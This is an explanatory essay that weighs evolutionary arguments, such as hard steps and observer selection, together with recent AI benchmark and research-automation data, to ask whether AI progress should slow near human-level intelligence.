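The estimate starts with the world's insects, which number about 10^19. If each has 100,000 neurons, roughly as many as a fruit fly, that makes 10^24 neurons, and the estimate raises this to 10^25 to include all other animals. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed 10^16. If computers kept becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, closing the gap would take between 100 and 190 years.

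A developer could avoid much of this work. Evolution selected heavily for traits such as resistance to parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether avoiding such waste would cut the computing power needed by 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten. Saving 25 would bring even the highest estimate within a thousand times the power of the 2012 machine, but saving 5 would leave even the lowest at ten billion times its power. We therefore can't tell from the calculation whether rerunning evolution is practical, only that it would be hopeless without much better search methods.

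Their figures also suggest that very little of the search took place in hominins. Before farming, there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them, and the hominin line covers only about 6 million of the billion years. Hominins therefore account for less than a billionth of the total. Human neurons have more connections than most, and selection on hominin brains may have been unusually strong, but these corrections are small compared with a factor of a billion. Starting from an ape, evolution needed very few further trials to reach a human, unless the trials on Earth were extraordinarily lucky.

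### Only successful planets have observers

We can't easily rule out such luck by looking at our own history. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, an extreme case that Shulman and Bostrom use, everyone who asks how it evolved would live on one of those planets. Because of this observer selection effect, we may not be able to infer from our existence alone whether intelligence was easy to evolve.

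Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. All the people created after heads are in the first ten rooms, compared with 1% of those created after tails, so learning that you are in one of these rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours possibilities with more people in them. This made tails 100 times as likely as heads before you saw your room number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

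Under the second approach, our existence favours easy evolution of intelligence over the extreme case by a factor of about 10^1000, because easy evolution would produce that many times as many planets with observers like us. No evidence from biology could outweigh that factor. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to settling a question about evolution almost without looking at biological evidence.

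The first approach requires evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort. Abilities that evolved more than once provide some, since observers need them to evolve only in their own ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Its descendants include octopuses, crows and elephants, all of which learn well and use tools. So evolving fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

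These lineages could still all have inherited something that evolved by luck. Eyes, for example, evolved in many groups of animals, but all eyes use a family of proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had. None of these other lineages reached human-level intelligence either, though that may only be because humans got there first.

Some philosophers disagree and think our existence is evidence that life arises fairly easily. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes an objection by Daniel Whitmire, who argues that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before we knew it had happened. Similar reasoning might apply to intelligence.

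### Hard steps and lockpickers

The physicist Brandon Carter looked at timing instead, noting in 1983 that intelligent life took a large part of the Sun's lifetime to appear on Earth. If it usually evolved much faster than that, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it will tend to appear late on the few planets where it appears at all. Carter concluded that our ancestors had passed through one or more hard steps, transitions so unlikely that on most planets they would not happen in the time available.

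Hanson explained the consequences with a story about lockpicking, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. People try to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but everyone has only one hour for all five, and we hear only from those who succeed. One successful person's times are 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easiest locks took clearly less time than the others, but the other three took similar times, even though the hardest of them takes 100 times as long on average as the easiest.

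This happens because anyone who succeeds within the hour must have been lucky with every hard lock. Yudkowsky gives a simpler case with two locks, one taking anywhere from 0 to 200 hours and the other from 0 to 20, with every time equally likely. Among people who open both in two hours, spending an hour and a half on the first lock and half an hour on the second is as common as the reverse, so their times don't show which lock was harder.

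On a planet where intelligence evolves, hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over the planet's history, however hard each one was. The habitable time left after the last step should be about as long as the typical gap between steps. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for roughly another billion, which suggests a handful of hard steps. If there were seven, only about a fifth of the planets that evolve intelligence would do so as early as Earth did.

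*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes our late arrival as only weak evidence that life rarely develops into intelligence.

### Could the step from ape to human have been hard?

Yudkowsky thinks the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short for a hard step. Shulman and Bostrom are slightly more cautious and conclude that at most one has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

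Suppose there were five hard steps, the last of which has only just happened, and the other four fell at random points in Earth's 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those four fell within the last six million years is about 0.5%, so two hard steps in the hominin line would be a remarkable coincidence. One hard step would be just as surprising if it could not have begun before there were apes like our common ancestor with chimpanzees, because the whole wait for it would then have fitted into six million years. The chance that any of the four fell within the last 50 million years or so, since our ancestors were about as clever as mice, is 4.4%. This fits Yudkowsky's judgement that a hard step in that period is improbable but not quite impossible.

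However, the wait for the last step might have begun much earlier, if any fairly clever social animal could have taken it. If that step produces observers, they will always find that it happened recently. The timing is therefore compatible with one extraordinary piece of luck in hominins. Carter's first two candidates for hard steps were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) similarly considers the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks.

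If language was a hard step for evolution, AI developers have already avoided it by training models on what people have written. More generally, Yudkowsky argues that such steps are unlikely to be permanent barriers to engineers. A problem that blind search solves after 10^100 attempts may be easy for somebody who can plan. Evolution may have taken about a billion years each to produce complex cells and many-celled animals, but engineers routinely make complicated things out of complicated parts.

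He also suggests that an earlier hard step in AI might look like many different systems getting stuck at about the same point, somewhere below the level of a mouse. Whoever got past that point might find the rest easy. Nothing like this has held back language models, though it is hard to say what the level of a mouse would mean for a system without a body.

### A history without hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps at all in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They consider the five most popular candidates, which are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They propose as an alternative that complex life had to wait for the planet to change, for instance until the air held enough oxygen, and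 that each transition then followed fairly quickly.

The main evidence that these steps were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. The first organisms to make a transition may have occupied the niche and kept later ones out, or other lines may have made the same transition and died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently acquired similar structures 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know they had existed.

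The same could be true of humans. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, or even among primates generally, before our species drove the others to extinction. They say they have proposed a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not refuted it.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He grants that any one of the known transitions might have been waiting for the right conditions. But the gaps between the main transitions are roughly equal to each other and to the time Earth has left. We would expect both facts if there were hard steps, and otherwise the match looks like a coincidence. He also argues that some step must be extremely improbable, because we see no sign of other civilisations spreading through space. This second argument doesn't tell us much about hominins, since the improbable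 step could be the origin of life or could still lie ahead of us.

The two sides disagree mainly about the billions of years before apes. If Mills and colleagues are right, intelligence on a planet like Earth needed time more than luck, and the observer selection effect matters little. If Hanson is right, hominins may have had at most one lucky break. Neither view implies that intelligence became harder and harder to improve between ape and human.

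### AI's progress through the human range

If gains in intelligence are about as hard for engineers as they were for evolution, AI progress should not slow sharply as it approaches human ability. One way to check is to use measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long a skilled person needs for various tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. The table gives the figures from *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026).

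| Year | Model | Length of task | Multiple of the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds | – |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 8 |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes | 10 |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours | 9 |
| Early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 2 |

The tasks models can do have grown from ones that take a person half a minute to ones that take more than a working day, at a roughly constant proportional rate. The last increase took only a few months, so it isn't a sign of slowing.

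The research group Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used measure, combines many tests into a single scale. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record.

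The acceleration may have been a one-time gain. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's progress was roughly steady before and after its one speedup. Both may have sped up because they adopted large-scale training in reasoning, Anthropic about a year after OpenAI. Others credit the second acceleration to AI tools that help with research. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) finds that a single jump followed by a milder increase in pace fits Anthropic's record quite well, which is consistent with both explanations.

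Another measure, pretraining loss, changed more abruptly. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's results on its own computer code and argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from this kind of prediction. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between, went from falling about 2% a year to falling 14%.

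But loss leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve and makes the same point about what it omits.

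A model trained only to imitate human writing might level off near human ability because it has nothing better to imitate, even if intelligence is no harder to improve there. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers gives models a way to go further.

### Faster progress or more effort

These all measure progress per year, but as with hominins, a year is a poor unit of effort. This is because developers have used more and more computing power and hired more researchers, and AI now does some of the work.

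The doubling in pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index could reflect better returns to effort or faster growth in effort. If, for illustration, the total effort behind the best models tripled every year both before and after 2024, each tripling would have added twice as many points after 2024 as before, so returns would have improved. If effort instead began to grow ninefold a year, each year would contain two triplings, and returns would be unchanged.

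The same doubt applies to the fall in loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the model it finished around March 2026 combined two years of research, which let the company quickly use computing power it had been unable to use before. If so, part of the effort behind the sudden fall came earlier. Averaged over the nine months of rapid progress and the two years before them, loss fell by about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the earlier pace rather than seven times.

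This is only one reading of the data, and gw offers it as the default explanation until someone finds a better one. But it shows why we can't tell from a bend in a curve alone whether the problem became easier. Developers could find out much more easily than biologists can, because they know how many chips and people they used, but they publish little of this information.

### Returns to AI software research

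The fastest kind of takeoff would happen before new chip factories could be built, so the most useful number would be how much AI improves when research effort grows but computing power stays the same.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI that does its own research would keep speeding up under those conditions. After METR reported in November 2026 on how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

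What evolution found easy can still be hard for AI developers, because research needs experiments as well as labour, and experiments need computing power. Suppose that, with a fixed number of chips, effective effort grows as the square root of labour, so ten times the labour produces only about three times the effort. In the folding-in model, ability then grows faster than exponentially only if *b*, the exponent that describes returns, is above 2. Without this bottleneck, *b* would only have to be above 1. If *b* is 1.5, ability would explode without the bottleneck, but with it ability would grow roughly as the sixth power of time, so its percentage growth rate would fall.

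Estimates of how much AI already adds to researchers' work are rough. METR (2026) cites two reports based on what researchers said about their own productivity. One put the increase from AI at about four times and the other at about two, and both recommended a lot of caution. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Under standard economic assumptions, he infers that individual researchers became more than twice as productive. The productivity gain is smaller than the increase in code because writing code is only part of research.

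None of these figures measures returns. Researchers who work twice as fast will make new discoveries at the same pace as before if each discovery takes twice as much work.

Tests of AI as a researcher also give mixed results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

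These results are evidence that AI had not yet become a complete substitute for human researchers, but they are weaker evidence about whether the remaining gap is hard to close. The first test compared the models with a successful idea from a whole field, and most human researchers might also have failed to match it with the same budget. The second involved only two papers. A better test of returns would repeat the same tasks with each new generation of models and record how much effort went into the improvement.

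### Where human level is

To find out whether progress slows near human level, we have to know when AI reaches that level. The equivalent judgment is fairly easy for hominins, because each species had a full set of abilities that had to be good enough for survival, but the abilities of AI systems are far more uneven.

Suppose an AI is three times as good as a human expert at mathematics, equal to the expert at programming, and a fifth as good at choosing promising research questions. The average of these scores is 140% of human level. The cube root of their product, which gives more weight to weaknesses, is 84%, and the lowest score is 20%. Depending on the measure, the system is well above human level, just below it, or far below it, so a slowdown "near human level" would mean something different in each case.

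This affects measurements of AI progress. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares Epoch AI's index with Anthropic's, which had given a different picture of recent progress. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and long practical tasks, while progress in mathematics affects Epoch AI's more. He thinks programming matters more for starting a feedback loop.

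Researchers can avoid having to decide when AI as a whole reached human level by looking at one task at a time. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each one. Researchers could use such a list to study whether progress on a particular task slowed once AI matched people at it.

Unevenness can also change the shape of a takeoff. If AI does four fifths of research work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research becomes only five times as fast. Automating half of what remains makes it ten times as fast, and leaving people with 1% makes it a hundred times as fast. Steady progress in automating tasks would therefore look slow for a long time and then very sudden, even if no task was harder to automate than the one before.
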